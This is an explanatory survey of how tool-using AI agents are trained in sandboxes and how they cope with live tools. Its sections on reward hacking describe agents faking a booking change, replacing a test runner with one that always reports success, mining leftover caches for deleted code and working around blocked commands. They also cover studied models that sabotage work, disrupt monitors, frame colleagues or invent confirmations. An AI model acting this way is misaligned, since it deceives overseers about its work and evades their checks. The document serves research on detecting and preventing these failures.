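A developer can avoid this problem by training a model to test unfamiliar tools, instead of teaching it facts about particular ones. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called ToolMaster, which trains the model in two stages, both using tasks from ToolBench.

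In the first stage, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, acts as a teacher. It makes a plan, tries the tools on sample inputs, and then solves the task, correcting any mistakes. The researchers keep only successful attempts that include a plan, a test of the tools and a correction. The smaller model learns to imitate these attempts on 1,500 tasks.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on 800 more tasks, using GRPO with four attempts per task. Each attempt gets one point for following the required format and another if DeepSeek-V3 judges the task solved. Testing a tool receives no points, so training should preserve tool testing only where it leads to better answers.

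In one example, the task was to find how many more letters "Lori" has than the first name of Frances Freeling Broderip's sibling. The ToolMaster model first tried the tool for extracting first names on the two names in the question. It then found the sibling, Tom Hood, and gave the correct answer, which is one. A model trained with ToolRL, another reinforcement learning method, made up an input called "output_format" and got an error. It made the same mistake with a second tool and eventually gave up.

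The most relevant results come from two benchmarks that the researchers didn't use for training. TMDB involves over 50 functions for searching a film database. ToolHop has over 3,000 small tools, and its questions require several in sequence. The researchers compared ToolMaster with imitation of the teacher's ordinary solutions and with FTRL, which uses reinforcement learning based on feedback from tools:

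| Training | TMDB, Qwen2.5-7B | ToolHop, Qwen2.5-7B | TMDB, Qwen3-8B | ToolHop, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 16.7% | 79.0% | 38.6% |
| Imitation of ordinary solutions | 65.0% | 27.4% | 70.0% | 43.7% |
| FTRL | 56.0% | 29.1% | 81.0% | 40.3% |
| ToolMaster | 86.0% | 37.4% | 82.0% | 45.0% |

Imitating ordinary solutions made both models worse at using TMDB, which suggests they had learned routines specific to the training tools. ToolMaster did better in every column, but its average lead over the best alternative was 10.7 points with Qwen2.5-7B and only 2.9 with the newer Qwen3-8B. This may be because newer models already do some of this testing on their own.

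On StableToolBench, whose tasks resemble the training data, ToolMaster raised Qwen2.5-7B from 43.4% to 66.4%. A version that learned from ordinary solutions in the first stage reached 61.5%. The habit of testing tools therefore accounts for about five of the 23 points, and most of the rest came from learning to use tools in the usual way.

ToolMaster's training stores the habit of trying out tools in the agent's weights, but what the agent learns about a particular tool stays in its context and disappears when the task ends. Without notes, the agent would have to work out the ferry tool's date format again for every customer.

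### Making practice tasks easier to learn from

Models often fail too many attempts for reinforcement learning to work. Suppose a task consists of four requests, and a model has a 50% chance of completing each one. It completes all four in about 6% of attempts. If only complete success earns a reward, there is a 77% chance that four attempts will all earn zero. No attempt is then better than average, so the model learns nothing from the task. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) reports unstable training and limited gains when models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters had to complete a whole task to earn a reward.

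ToolMaster reduces this problem by starting with a teacher's examples. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Fine-tune the Agent, Tune the Environment*, change the practice environment instead, so that a model can learn without examples. Their method, Environment Tuning, has three parts:

- **A curriculum** arranges the training in stages instead of starting with the full difficulty.
- **Corrective feedback** tells the agent how to fix a mistake. With the ferry tool, "Error: invalid date" might become "Error: write the date as day/month/year".
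- **Progress rewards** give credit for part of a task. An agent that completes three of the four requests might earn 0.75 instead of 0.

In each round, the agent attempts a task, uses the feedback to correct its tool calls and receives credit for its progress. Training then makes the better attempts more likely.

The researchers used only 400 problems from BFCL, whose longer tasks involve simulated tools for managing files, controlling a vehicle, trading and booking travel. They report results competitive with strong baselines on similar problems. Environment Tuning also did better on other kinds of tasks than training on examples, which often made performance collapse.

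*SEAL* (2026), which uses Environment Tuning as a baseline, notes that people have to write that method's error hints by hand. They must already know how the tool works, so the method can't discover an undocumented rule. It can teach an agent to read and respond to errors, which should help with other tools. But most real tools give less helpful errors, and a model that has always practised with hints may rely on them.

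*Environments as Scaffold* (2026) also adds information to tools' outputs, for example by confirming that a call has worked instead of returning nothing. It trains agents on the file and vehicle tools and tests them on trading and travel. Testing on new tools measures general skill better than testing on new problems for the same tools, though all four sets come from one benchmark and so probably have similar conventions.

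### Exploration as a separate skill

Giving an agent time to explore is useful only if it explores well. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents explore separately from how well they complete tasks. They let agents take up to 100 steps without a task in three text-based worlds. The agent moves objects around a house in ALFWorld, does simple experiments in ScienceWorld, and makes items from hidden recipes in TextCraft.

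Their measure, Exploration Checkpoint Coverage, is the share of important facts about a world that an agent discovers. The researchers extract a list of places, objects and possible actions from the program that runs the world. An agent gets credit for an object if the object appears in the result when the agent interacts with or examines something, and for an action if it performs the action successfully. If the ferry tool had four such facts and an agent discovered three, the agent's coverage would be 75%.

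After exploring, each agent wrote a summary for a small model, Qwen3-4B, which then attempted tasks in the same world. This table shows the averages across the three worlds:

| Agent that explored | Coverage | Change in Qwen3-4B's success rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
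| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks made both small models explore less. In one ALFWorld bedroom, a model trained this way looked around once and declared it was finished. Summaries from poor explorers also did slightly more harm than good, so advice based on a few observations can be worse than none. Claude Opus 4.5 explored well without special training, so the problem may mainly affect smaller models.

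To teach exploration, Ye and colleagues alternated between two kinds of practice. For every five attempts at a task, rewarded for success, the model made one attempt at free exploration, rewarded for coverage. These are the average success rates afterwards:

| Model and training | Starting the task at once | Exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tasks and exploration | 70.9% | 73.1% |
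| Qwen3-4B, tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploration training improved the models even when they had no time to explore before a task. One reason may be that they responded better to failure. In unsuccessful attempts, models trained only on tasks repeated actions 63.4% of the time and never recovered from an error, while models with exploration training repeated actions 24.9% of the time and recovered from errors 20.1% of the time. In one kitchen, a model without the training kept trying to cool a mug with the fridge without first walking to the fridge.

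These results are encouraging but modest, and none of the worlds contained real online tools. The coverage reward also requires a complete list of everything the agent could find, which a developer has for a practice world but not for an unfamiliar service. An agent can also see a fact without understanding it. For example, a model that received two lists of 20 sailings would have seen all the evidence for the ferry tool's limit, but might still not realise the lists were incomplete.

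The reward for exploring sometimes has to be temporary. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), agents that could run code while solving problems got errors such as missing imports and undefined variables. They soon stopped using code and reasoned only in text. A bonus for each tool call kept them practising, but later it competed with the reward for correct answers, so the researchers reduced it as training went on.

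### Where agents practise

An agent that practices on real services learns how they actually behave, including rules that nobody wrote down. But real services can be slow, charge for each call or stop working. Wang, Fang and colleagues limited their experiments to free services that responded quickly. The services' answers also change over time. A forecast for tomorrow's weather, for example, depends on when the agent asks, so the researchers checked whether the agent had made the correct tool call rather than whether its answer was right.

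Programs that imitate real services are more stable. StableToolBench stores earlier responses from online services and simulates a service when it is unavailable. ToolHop's tools run on the researchers' own computers, without network delay. A developer can reset such programs after every attempt and run thousands of copies at once. But they include only the behaviour someone recorded or thought to program. If the imitation ferry tool returned all 31 sailings, an agent could practise with it for weeks and never learn about the real tool's limit.

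Developers can also create tools that don't imitate a particular service. In *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2026) turned programming exercises into practice environments. One exercise asks for the number closest to a target in a sorted list. Normally, the solver sees the list and writes a program. In CodeGym, the agent can't see the list. It has one tool that reveals the list's length and the target, another that reveals the number at a chosen position, and a third for submitting an answer.

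If the hidden list is 2, 5, 9, 14, 20 and the target is 8, the agent might look up the third number, then the first and second, and submit 9. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A language model writes these environments from existing exercises and their solutions. The model also writes examples of how to use each tool, but the agent doesn't see them and has to learn from outputs and errors.

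A language model may write an environment that nobody can solve, so the researchers also have it write ten programs that attempt a solution using only the available tools. They keep the environment if at least one program passes every test. They also remove tasks that Qwen2.5-32B solves more than once in four attempts, because they consider these too easy. The remaining tasks need between 10 and 256 tool calls, and each environment has at least four tools.

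CodeGym has over 80,000 tasks in 13,000 environments, far more than anyone could write by hand. After training on them, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy rose by 8.7 points on τ-Bench, a test of customer-service tasks with tools it had not practised on. CodeGym's answers are easy to check, and its environments take little compute to run. But programming exercises have precise goals and tools that follow exact rules, so they offer little practice with vague requests or misleading documentation.

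Practice also has to include the right kind of difficulty. *EnvFactory* (2026) generates environments automatically, and its training raised Qwen3-4B's score on BFCL's longer tasks from 33.5% to 48.5%. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) compared EnvFactory's 8-billion-parameter model with its own model of the same size. They scored almost the same on BFCL overall, at 77.6% and 78.6%, but the EnvFactory model scored 47.5 points lower on τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-Bench. An agent may be good at making correct calls without being able to keep track of what it has learned and changed. Customer service requires this tracking because, for example, an agent can't refund a ticket it has already exchanged.

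### The cost of exploring and the choice of what to try

Exploration can take many calls and tokens. Simulated trial and error allowed up to 12,000 calls for its 50 services, and SynWorld used 6 to 8 million tokens. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the agent will use the tools. If exploring the ferry tool takes 30 calls and the notes save two calls per task, the agent recovers those calls after 15 tasks, provided the tool doesn't change. The notes may also prevent wrong answers, which could matter more than the saved calls.

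ToolMaster doesn't require much work in advance, but it tests tools during each task. On StableToolBench, its model averaged 5.8 calls per task, compared with 2.7 for the untrained model. Exploring too little can also hurt performance. In ALFWorld, Ye and colleagues found that notes from only ten steps of exploration lowered another model's success rate, even when the exploring model had been trained to explore.

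Some calls are also dangerous. An agent that tests a booking-cancellation tool on a real account may cancel someone's holiday. Gao, Huang and colleagues warn that ToolMaster's tendency to try unknown tools makes such accidents more likely, and recommend safeguards or a sandbox for tools that can change data.

Even in a sandbox, an agent can't try everything. A tool with three inputs and ten plausible values for each has 1,000 possible calls, and ten tools can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Without a task to guide it, the agent needs a way to decide which experiments are worth running.

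Simulated trial and error uses a list of past requests to make new ones more varied. With the list, every request it invented for the weather service was different, compared with 71.7% without it. Play2Prompt favors hard questions, and removing this preference lowered scores on StableToolBench by 1 to 1.5 points. The preference needs a quality check, because nonsensical questions can also be hard. *GRADUS* (2026) derives a curriculum from the tools themselves and uses programs to check the results. ToolObserver avoids choosing between variety and difficulty by exploring only what a real task requires, but the user has to wait while it learns.

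None of these strategies is designed to find silent faults. An agent could find some by requesting the same information in two ways. With the ferry tool, it could search the whole day, then search again from noon. If the first list ends at 14:10 and the second includes evening ferries, the first must be incomplete, even though neither call produced an error.

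## How rewards go wrong inside training sandboxes

A sandbox protects real systems while an agent practises, but training still needs a grader to decide which attempts succeeded, and the grader can be wrong. Suppose a travel company trains an agent to change ferry bookings. A customer called Ana has a ticket for 3 May and wants to travel on 4 May. One of the agent's tools reserves a place on the new sailing and then updates the booking. Another only edits the text of a booking, which is useful for correcting misspelt names. The agent uses the second tool to replace "3 May" with "4 May", then tells Ana that she is booked for 4 May, even though it hasn't reserved a place for her on that sailing.

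Developers usually rely on three kinds of grader, and each could pass this attempt:

| Grader | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test | Whether the booking has the date 4 May | Pass |
| Comparison of the database before and after | Whether the date changed and everything else stayed the same | Pass |
| Judge model with a list of criteria | Whether the agent found the right booking, changed the date and told the customer | Pass |

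The failure would show up in the ferry company's passenger list, but no grader checks that list because it is outside the travel company's database. Training can then turn the mistake into a habit. If a fifth of the sailings in the practice tasks are full, the proper tool fails a fifth of the time, so an agent that relies on it gets an average reward of 0.8, while an agent that edits the text gets 1 every time.

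### Blind spots and how to cover them

Automated tests take few resources to run and give consistent results, but an agent that writes code can often interfere with them. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) built programming tasks with three deliberate weaknesses of this kind. A program could stop early with the code that signals success, return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, or add a configuration file that changes the test results.

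Closing the known gaps may not stop cheating. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, wrote tests that an agent could not overwrite, and expected cheating on them to take real reasoning. But OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b learned to bypass the tests by putting a dummy that always reports success in place of the program that runs commands.

One remedy is a second test that the agent can't influence. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes programming problems with 26 kinds of flawed test and one secure test. A solution that passes a flawed test but fails the secure one is probably a hack, so developers can measure how often training produces hacks. The travel company could likewise compare a small sample of bookings with the real passenger list, even if checking every booking would be too slow.

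Comparing the environment before and after an attempt can reveal side effects that a single test would miss, such as the deletion of another customer's booking. But the developer has to decide what to record and which changes are acceptable. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario from the AI safety company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This would pass a check that compared only free space, and a list of deleted files would reveal the damage only if it also showed which ones were in use.

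Developers can cover this gap by placing things in the sandbox that a proper solution would leave alone, such as a large file that someone needs, and counting any change to them as a failure. This check doesn't catch misconduct that changes nothing. If an agent reads a customer's private messages to find a booking number, the database is the same afterwards, and only a log of what the agent opened would show the intrusion.

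A judge model can assess qualities that a simple program can't, such as whether an explanation is clear, but it often sees only the record of the attempt. In Ana's case, the record contains a successful tool call and a friendly message, so the attempt meets every criterion. Agents may also learn to tailor their writing to the judge. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that adapts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. It notes that training versions of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without any special prompt. A fixed list of criteria is easy to exploit this way. Cursor gives the example of a model that splits code into artificially small functions to improve its complexity score.

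The judge can do better if it can check the facts itself, as when OpenAI gives a grader web access to check a chatbot's answers. With the ferry company's passenger list, the judge could find out that Ana has no place. But a judge with access to the facts can still draw the wrong conclusion, as Williams and colleagues found with their booking chatbot.

Even with a perfect grader, when a sailing is full, an agent can earn a reward only if the developer also rewards accurate reports that the task is impossible. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) studied coding agents that faced defective tests. Agents with a tool for reporting problems and a policy against reward hacking cheated significantly less, and the developers learned about more defects. In training, the reward would have to depend on whether the report was true. Otherwise an agent could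 learn to declare every sailing full, much as Composer learned to ask live users needless questions.

### Answers left behind in the sandbox

Sometimes the test is sound but the sandbox contains part of the answer. Cursor trained its coding agent Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one way of making them, called feature deletion. An agent receives a working program with a large set of tests and removes one feature without breaking the rest. Composer then has to write the feature again, and it earns a reward if the tests for that feature pass. The method can produce many realistic tasks because the code and tests already exist.

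As Composer became more capable, it found things that the deletion had left behind. In one task, it worked out the format of a cache left by a Python type checker, a program that checks whether functions receive the right kinds of data. It used the cache to recover a deleted function's signature (its name and the inputs it takes). In another task, it converted compiled Java code back into readable form to reconstruct the interface of an outside library.

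Rewarding Composer for recovering old code trains the wrong skill, even though an engineer who had lost some source code might sensibly do the same. Composer was supposed to practise writing features, and a user who asks for a new feature has no old copy for it to find. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the situation the task imitates. Tests alone can't detect this, because a solution based on recovered code passes as easily as newly written code.

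Cursor found these cases with AI agents that serve as monitoring tools. Once developers know about a leak, they can remove the leftover files or withhold the reward. But if developers block one route, an agent may try others. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried to get around the block with different commands.

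Monitoring also misses some cheating. NIST had people confirm every successful case that its review tool found, but warns that the tool may have overlooked others. The UK AI Security Institute tested the automated monitor it uses to find cheating in its own evaluations on examples identified by hand, but still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. A developer who trains on every attempt that a monitor passes will therefore reward some hacks, most often the kinds that the monitor is worst at finding.

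A final pass or fail can also hide smaller mistakes. Composer may make hundreds of tool calls in one attempt, so a call to a tool that doesn't exist barely affects the reward for the whole task. To correct this, Cursor inserts a hint where the mistake happened, such as a list of the available tools. It then uses the hint in training the way the hindsight methods use a user's complaint, but only at that point in the attempt. Cursor also applied the method to coding style and communication, though its post gives no figures for the effect.

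### When a learned reward stops matching real outcomes

When real outcomes take too long or cost too much to measure for every attempt, a developer can use a reward model to predict them instead. Gao and colleagues had shown that such predictions become misleading as training continues, but their experiments used a larger reward model as the ground truth. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem against real outcomes.

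Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. A proposal's true value is the improvement it produces in a real training run. One run can take about 45 hours of processor time, and a typical course of reinforcement learning would need 25,600 runs, costing over $16 million. Instead of running each proposal, they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol the records of 100 real experiments and had it predict how much each new proposal would help.

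Qwen wrote eight proposals at a time, and training made the ones with above-average predictions more likely. To see whether this pushed Qwen in the right direction, the researchers carried out four of its proposals in each of 60 situations that they had kept out of training. They counted how often the prediction and the real result fell on the same side of their averages:

| Training step | Agreement with a fixed reward | Agreement with a recalibrated reward |
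|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 128 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

With the fixed reward, agreement had fallen to about 0.5 by step 64, and by step 128 training was wrong more often than right. Among the proposals that training made more likely, the share that were actually below average rose from 18% at step 16 to 55%. The two versions still used the same 100 records at step 16, so the gap between them at that step gives some idea of how much the figures vary by chance. The fall in agreement from 0.78 to 0.43 is more than three times that gap.

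For the recalibrated version, the researchers paused training four times. Each time, they carried out between 31 and 38 of the proposals that GPT-6 Sol then rated highest and added the results to its records, leaving its weights unchanged. To check that the new records made the difference, they had GPT-6 Sol score the same proposals from step 96 with the old records and with the new ones. It ranked 46% of pairs correctly with the old records and 61% with the new ones.

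One proposed change shows how the fixed reward went wrong. It altered how much text a small model called NanoChat processed between weight updates. GPT-6 Sol had no record of this change and predicted an improvement, but on average the change made NanoChat worse. With the fixed reward, the share of NanoChat proposals that included the change grew from about 30% to 79% by step 64. In the other version, the first recalibration included seven trials of the change, five of which made NanoChat worse. GPT-6 Sol then began to predict that the change would do harm, and by step 64 the share had fallen to 8%.

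The results depended heavily on which proposals were checked. When Lin and colleagues checked the highest-rated proposals, Qwen's proposals for one large group of models reduced prediction error by an average of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. Checking random proposals instead gave a reduction of 10.8, less than the 14.8 from a fixed reward with the same total of 200 real results. One random check included a change that worked well on its training task, and GPT-6 Sol then favoured that change even where it did harm. Training is about to make high-rated proposals more common, so errors there are the most urgent to find.

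Tool training uses the same kind of substitute when a model imitates a real service, as in StableToolBench. An agent that trains against the imitation will gradually favour calls that the imitation wrongly accepts. Lin and colleagues' remedy would be to pause training at intervals, send the highest-rated kinds of call to the real tool and correct the imitation with the results. Their exact figures probably don't apply to tools, because the result of a training run is harder to predict than a tool's response. How long a learned reward stays useful will depend on the tool and on how quickly the agent's behaviour changes.

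### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

An agent that learns to cheat in a sandbox might also behave badly elsewhere. Anthropic reported such an effect in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They first told a model about certain hacks, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents about them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training environments, where the hacks worked.

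After the model had learned to cheat, researchers tested it for wider misbehaviour with six evaluations, which included opportunities to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious people, disrupt a monitoring system and frame a colleague. The model misbehaved strongly and consistently across the evaluations. Training on the documents alone had not raised its average misbehaviour score, which suggests that practising cheating caused the increase.

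Yudelson and Ivanov's summary of the study lists three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, giving the model safety training across a wide variety of situations, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. A model that cheats with permission is still following instructions, so learning to cheat is less likely to teach it to disobey.

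Golechha and colleagues at UK AISI repeated the study with four open models and public programming tasks. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described the hacks, even though it also told them not to cheat. Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. One of the worst models, a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo, framed a colleague in 65% of tests but scored 5.5% or less on each of the other five evaluations, for an average of 12.8%. The invented documents alone raised the average for two of the four models, so cheating can't explain all of their misbehaviour.

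They could not confirm the benefit of inoculation prompting either. When they trained one model with six different prompts, the model disrupted monitors and framed colleagues most often after training with prompts that permitted or requested hacking. This is the opposite of what Anthropic found, though a test on one small model is weak evidence against the method.

Yudelson and Ivanov let GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, discover hacks for themselves in a varied set of programming tasks, without hints or documents. The models then cheated more on some new tasks, but scored close to zero on Anthropic's six evaluations, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted monitors, as it had before training. The researchers also tried to provoke wider misbehaviour by telling the models that hacking was evil while continuing to reward it, but this had almost no effect.

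The models could become broadly misaligned, since both did when the researchers trained them on insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned specific tricks instead of a general disposition. They also suggest that the invented documents in the earlier studies may have taught models to associate reward hacking with a malicious character. A commenter on their post mentions several unpublished attempts to produce wider misbehaviour that also failed, so published studies may make the effect look more common than it is.

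In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a follow-up from Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model on 80 of the company's environments that they knew to be hackable. The resulting misbehaviour was narrower than in the 2025 study but severe. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building biological weapons. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorised attacks. When a task had no clear grader, the trained model appeared well behaved and showed no evidence of self-preservation or sabotage of research.

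Cheating therefore seems to carry over to other scored tasks, at least when they resemble the practice tasks. Whether it also changes a model's behaviour when it isn't being scored depends on the model and the training, and nobody has yet separated their effects. The carry-over to scored tasks is serious enough on its own for a company that trains agents to use tools. Qi and colleagues' model passed ordinary alignment tests, so a company also needs tests in which the agent could score better by doing something harmful.

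Qi and colleagues don't expect developers to eliminate reward hacking from very large training runs. They recommend attacking each environment before training to find its weaknesses, monitoring the training records, and using inoculation prompting to limit the harm from hacks that get through. Developers should also check for hacks in any examples that a model learns to imitate before sandbox training. *Countdown-Code* scores each solution both by whether it passes the tests and by whether its mathematics is correct. Models learned to hack when only 1% of the imitation examples contained hacks, and later reinforcement learning strengthened this behavior. Methods such as ToolMaster, which begin with a teacher's successful attempts, could pass on the teacher's shortcuts in the same way.

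### Cheating by finished models

Gray Swan now publishes cheating rates for models that are already on the market. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, tests agents in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. Faisal reports these rates:

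| Model | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain, though the gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

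MIRI's overview also covers disclosures by several developers in 2026 that agents had reached real systems from test environments. The agents did this during evaluations, not while learning to use tools. Qi and colleagues tentatively suggest that reward hacking in earlier training may have contributed.

Gray Swan's rates can't settle that question because they describe finished models, which differ in their data, rewards and safety training. A low rate could mean that the developer built better sandboxes, removed more hacks from the training data or trained the model to stop hacking afterwards. To isolate the effect of one method, researchers have to compare versions of the same model trained with and without it. Golechha and colleagues did this by training some models in identical environments with the hacks disabled. One of those models also became slightly more misaligned, although it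 had no hacks to learn.

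## How sandbox-learned tool skills hold up in real use

Suppose the travel company corrects its grader, and its agent learns to change ferry bookings properly in the sandbox. The company then connects the agent to the real ferry service. The tools have the same names as before, but several things can differ:

| Difference | Example in live use | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent could refund any ticket in the sandbox, but its live account has a limit of €200 | Ask a member of staff to approve larger refunds |
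| Rate limits | The service rejects more than 60 searches a minute | Wait, then continue |
| Silent failures | A search returns an empty list because a database is down | Check another way before telling the customer there are no ferries |
| Changed interfaces | The ferry company renames the input "date" to "departure_date" | Read the new description and correct the call |
| Irreversible actions | The agent cancels Ana's old ticket first, and someone else takes the last place on the new sailing | Reserve the new place before cancelling |
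| A person who changes their mind | Ana asks for 4 May, then writes "actually, make it the 5th" while the agent is working | Stop, check what it has already done and change the plan |

These differences can combine. If a payment call times out, the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through. Trying again could charge Ana twice, and giving up could leave her without a ticket. In the sandbox, a second attempt does no harm unless the developer thought to simulate double charges.

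### When a tool call fails

Ordinary errors can undo much of an agent's skill. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) alters 199 short tasks from five existing benchmarks in 22 ways, each based on a reported software fault or earlier research. In six of the alterations, the agent's first tool call returns an error, such as a timeout, a rate limit or a denied permission. The agent's score then depends on what it does in its next turn.

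Researchers tested 21 models, mostly open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Errors lowered accuracy by about 30 points on average. Misleading information about tools lowered it by about 40 points, for example when a tool's name suggested a low price but its description listed a higher one. Typos and rephrased requests lowered it by less than 5 points. Larger models did better on the original tasks but were not consistently better at handling errors.

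Four versions of the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B, show how training affects recovery:

| Training | Accuracy without errors | Accuracy when the first call fails |
|---|---|---|
| No tool training | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Imitation of correct examples | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on altered tasks | 64.3% | 41.2% |

The first three versions are almost equally accurate when no tool calls fail, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed that imitation had nearly destroyed the model's ability to recover when they do. The altered tasks in the last row contained typos, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions, but no failed calls. Training on them still recovered about 27% of the accuracy that the model trained on ordinary tasks lost when calls failed. One reason is that the model gave up less often. It made no second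 call in 34% of its failures, down from 47%.

This is evidence for varied practice but not for exploration, because the reward compared each call with a known correct one and the models did not learn by using working tools. The scoring gives full credit for repeating the correct call after any error. Retrying makes sense after a rate limit, but not when the agent lacks permission, and it could be harmful after a payment times out. A model that scores well may therefore retry too often on some live services.

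### Recognising when a task is impossible

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing sandbox learning. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on map searches and calculations, one by imitating successful examples and the other by reinforcement learning in a sandbox that returned only basic error codes. They trained both until they performed well with unchanged tools, then tested them on 880 examples with changes neither had seen.

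When a tool returned a message that it was obsolete and named a replacement, the sandbox-trained model usually switched, while the imitating model often continued as if the original call had worked. The sandbox-trained model also handled renamed tools better. But both models did badly when the tools had to be used in a new order, even though the documentation explained the change. Both also handled empty results poorly, and they got worse at trying something else the longer they trained.

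Neither model was good at reporting that it couldn't complete a task. If an essential tool failed and there was no alternative, the imitating model typically ignored the error and made up an answer. The sandbox-trained model often acknowledged the error, then made up an answer anyway. Its reward was designed on the assumption that every task had a solution, so it was never rewarded for stopping. Ana's agent could correctly note that the booking system was down and still give her an invented confirmation.

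Lv and colleagues fixed much of this by adding disturbances to 30% of the examples the model was trained to imitate. Some of these showed how to respond to unexpected results, and others showed when to stop. The share of impossible tasks that the model correctly refused rose from 0.2% to 99.6%, and the accuracy it lost when a tool redirected it fell from 45.3 points to 5.3. Whether training includes disturbances may therefore matter more than whether the model learns by imitation or by trial and error.

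### Tools that change

A developer can't practise with a future version of someone else's tool, and tools change quickly. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied MCP servers, which are programs that offer one or more tools to models through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. In weekly checks of remote servers, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over 12 weeks. Version histories of 515 servers showed that, by the latest version, the servers' developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%.

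To measure the effect on agents, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 update 123 servers in up to five rounds, imitating the kinds of changes they had seen. The updates were supposed to keep the original functions working. Twelve models attempted 201 tasks with both the original and the updated servers, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4's average fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell only from 7.15 to 6.77.

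In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tool description, it searched by city and found trains from every station. The updated description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up the codes, searched between just two stations and missed the other trains. No call failed, so the agent had no error to learn from.

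Most of these losses came from added tools and longer or different descriptions, which made planning harder. Outdated knowledge wasn't the cause, since the agents could read the new descriptions. Memories of the old tools could mislead an agent further, but giving GPT-5.4 a memory module raised its score on the updated servers from 6.24 to 6.71, recovering about half of the loss.

Liu and colleagues also tested agents on 50 real older versions of servers, and GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower on these than on the current versions. This shows that real differences between versions matter, but the test compared current versions with older ones rather than newer ones, and some of the older ones may have lacked features that the tasks needed.

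### Tests on live servers

In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) built tasks from agents' successful attempts to achieve goals on 121 live servers, with a sandbox for any server that could change data. For each task, they recorded the effects that a solution had to produce. For some tasks, they also listed forbidden effects, such as deleting the wrong record, and causing even one counted as failure.

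In a test of 24 models on 750 tasks, a task counted as solved only if a model succeeded three times out of three. The best model, Qwen3.7-Max, solved 51.2% of the tasks, and 31% of the tasks were not solved by any model. On average, the models solved 39% of tasks that needed one or two tools, 23% of those that needed three or four, and 13% of those that needed five or more. The test did not include the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so it doesn't show the limit of what agents can do.

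The models worked with recorded server responses, which kept the test the same for all of them. Reasonable calls missing from the recordings returned errors, so the scores probably understate what the models could do on the live servers. But live scoring would have been less consistent. When the researchers repeated 246 of the original attempts, only 33% of the completed calls produced the same effect. Nearly all the others worked but returned something different. The researchers excluded another 320 calls that failed for unknown reasons.

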